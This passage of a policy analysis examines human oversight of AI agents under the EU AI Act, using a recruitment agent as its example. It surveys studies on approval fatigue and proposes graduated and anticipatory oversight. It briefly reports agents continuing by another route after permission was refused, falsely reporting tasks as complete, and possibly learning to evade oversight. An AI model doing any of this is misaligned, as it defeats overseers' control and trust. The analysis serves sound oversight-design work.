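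A mistaken invitation does less harm than a mistaken rejection, but it uses up an interview place. If the agent fills all 60 places while the rejections await review, a recruiter who reverses a rejection has no interview to offer the applicant. Nannini and colleagues propose that software suspend only the actions that depend on a pending decision and continue with the rest. The agent could book 55 interviews and keep five places free until the recruiter has reviewed the rejections.

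The recruiter would not notice the translation problem at the gate, because they would see one accurate rejection at a time. The employer also has to check the round as a whole. It could hold every rejection until applications close and then compare the reasons across groups of applicants. Software could make this comparison and block the batch if, say, more than 10% of any group failed because of missing documents.

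The provider must also decide where to enforce these controls. It could instruct the agent in its prompt never to send a rejection without approval, but Nannini and colleagues regard such an instruction as a suggestion that the model may ignore. Language models learn from texts with many examples of people evading oversight, and later training may have rewarded a model for doing the same. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to enforce restrictions in the interface between the model and its tools. The hiring agent would have a function for drafting rejections, and the email system would send a draft only after a recruiter approved it. This is design-level oversight, whereas an instruction in the prompt has the same weakness as a procedure for staff, since it works only if the model follows it.

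Blocking one function may not be enough if another has the same effect. An agent that cannot send a rejection might still mark an application as closed, so nobody looks at it again. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still within the intended boundary. The provider therefore needs to list every action that can end someone's application and put a gate on each.

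### How people handle permission requests

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

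Anthropic has also studied how its customers supervise longer runs, using millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic's report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that the longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. These were extreme cases; the median was 45 seconds, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The summary dates the increase to between October 2025 and January 2026, so the longest runs may now be much longer.

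The same summary reports that the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions (human-in-the-loop oversight) to watching and intervening (human-on-the-loop oversight). This could be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes they prevented or missed.

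For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. The survey ran in August and September 2026 and covered seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

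Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to review the actions later.

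Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. This is another reason to doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias will change how they work.

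These figures are the developers' own estimates, and developers may understate a habit they consider careless or not notice it. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey platform, and did not aim for a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after checking for duplicates, bots and rushed answers. The associations they found do not establish what causes careless approval.

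*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. For example, approving a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Incident reports leave out the many runs in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is.

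### Whether more approvals give more oversight

A careful user will approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. It does not prove that they trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, so designers may misread users if they build a tool to stop asking after repeated approvals.

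An extra request improves oversight only if the reviewer can still judge the others properly. Suppose that 20 of the hiring agent's 4,000 actions are harmful, and that 16 of those are rejections. If the recruiter reviews only rejections, she will miss the other four harmful actions. She will still stop more harmful actions than if she reviewed everything, provided her catch rate rises by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to over 50%. That improvement seems likely if she has three minutes per decision instead of 15 seconds, though the employer should test it by planting wrong rejections in the queue.

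Permission requests also miss many of the problems people want to correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, the kind of problem that permission requests catch best. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that agents did more than they had asked without exceeding their permissions. A recruiter could approve every file a hiring agent opens and never learn that it has misunderstood the job description.

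Improving approval requests may help more than adding more of them. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The hiring agent's approval screen should therefore show the effect of the action. For example, a recruiter can check "Reject this applicant because she has no nursing certificate" against the certificate displayed beside it, whereas "Close record 312?" gives her nothing to judge.

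These findings may not fully apply to recruitment. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of the code, and they usually suffer from their own mistakes. Recruiters get less feedback because their mistakes affect applicants, who may never learn of them. Reviewing past decisions is therefore more important in hiring than the programming evidence alone would suggest.

### Graduated oversight under existing law

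Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 can work for agents if oversight varies from action to action. They base this on its requirement for commensurate measures and on the words "as appropriate and proportionate". On their reading, a person must approve an action beforehand only if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, for instance because nobody can undo the result. The controls in the hiring table follow this approach.

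They would also adjust the level for each individual action, using live data such as the model's confidence. For example, a credit score close to the lender's threshold would get more scrutiny than one far above it. Similarly, the hiring agent could send borderline rejections to a second recruiter.

One danger is that the amount of oversight then depends on the software itself, and its most confident mistakes get the least. The provider can prevent this by setting a minimum. Every rejection would need one recruiter's approval, and the live data could only add further checks.

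Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that companies intend to operate largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have distinct roles. An agent that finds and connects to new tools while running violates all three assumptions. Nannini and colleagues concede part of this point, since the Act gives a provider no way to compel the owner of such a tool to cooperate.

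The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents and weaker for a hiring agent with a fixed set of tools. The hiring agent may reach a rejection email by many routes, but if all of them pass through one send function, a gate on that function works without anyone predicting the route. The gate is less useful against harm that builds up across many actions. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a validated method for determining whether oversight remains proportionate to the risk across a whole chain of actions.

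### Whether current tools are good enough

Nannini and colleagues also claim that no existing runtime tool can deliver oversight of this kind. Some products keep inventories and compliance documents for whole systems, and others block forbidden actions. They argue that software is still needed to identify who has authority over a particular action, refer the action to that person before it happens, and record the decision and the reasons for it.

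They also find the logs of common agent frameworks inadequate. In their view, Article 12 requires that an auditor be able to reconstruct why an agent abandoned one plan for another, and which earlier result led it to do so. The agent's own account is not enough, because in tests they cite, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Someone auditing the hiring agent should therefore compare its list of invitations with the mail server's records.

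This criticism depends on a strict reading of the Act. Article 14 does not expressly require a new calculation for every action, and an authority might accept fixed rules for each type of action, like those in the hiring table. Nannini and colleagues also base their conclusion on legal and technical documents rather than product trials. A provider with seven types of action to control could build the necessary gates and records into its own recruitment software. Doing so would be much harder for a platform whose customers can connect hundreds of tools.

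Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully enter the EU market if its provider cannot trace how the agent's behaviour drifts. They wrote before the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, so their conclusion would apply to a hiring agent only from December 2027. Its provider has until then to build the missing records.

### Shaping the plan beforehand

Baum and colleagues argue that approving and interrupting actions will never be enough for agents. Checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while checking only the overall results comes too late to prevent some harm. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent starts. These terms form a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the hiring agent, they might include:

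- **Purposes:** find a qualified person by 1 June, but put fair treatment of applicants ahead of speed.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** use only the documents that applicants supply, and do not search their social media.
- **Considerations:** people who trained abroad may need longer to obtain documents.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to a recruiter if a qualification is unfamiliar, and pause if rejections in one group rise sharply.

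After each hiring round, the person in charge inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda, so nobody has to foresee everything at the outset. An employer that discovered the translation problem would add the point about documents at that review. This requires software that can represent reasons and their exceptions, keep records a person can read, and apply revisions before the next inspection.

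The person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish this from blame, because she owes an explanation and may have a good one. If the agenda was reasonable but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer too. This keeps her from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system she had little control over.

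Baum and colleagues match their proposal to the abilities listed in Article 14(4), but anticipatory oversight alone could not satisfy the article, because an agenda does not stop a faulty agent halfway through a round. They accept this and use the escalation triggers to bring back a person, so an employer would still need the approval gates and a stop function.

They also accept that an agenda can end up existing only for show, much like the empty procedural shell that Koulu warned of. An assessor could test for this by changing one item, such as the deadline for documents, and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

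The account is difficult for employers to apply because it covers only one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it can apply to an institution or to several people who share oversight. In a company, the head of recruitment might write the agenda, a lawyer might amend it and three recruiters might inspect the results. Unless the company specifies who can change what, each may assume that someone else has noticed the pattern of rejections.

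It is also unsettled whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification that makes the employer the provider under Article 25, and Baum and colleagues leave this open. As with other settings, the original provider could reduce the uncertainty by planning for such changes in its original conformity assessment.

Their most far-reaching conclusion concerns agents that cannot reliably follow an agenda. They call the record of agents already in use sobering and argue that companies should defer using high-risk agents if these need anticipatory oversight that current technology cannot support. They do not claim that using such an agent would always breach Article 14, since that depends on the case.

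Deferral may preserve the faults of the present process, including tired or biased recruiters, but an employer need not defer all of an agent's work. It could let the hiring agent request documents and book interviews, and leave all rejections to its recruiters until inspections of several rounds show that the agent keeps to its agenda.
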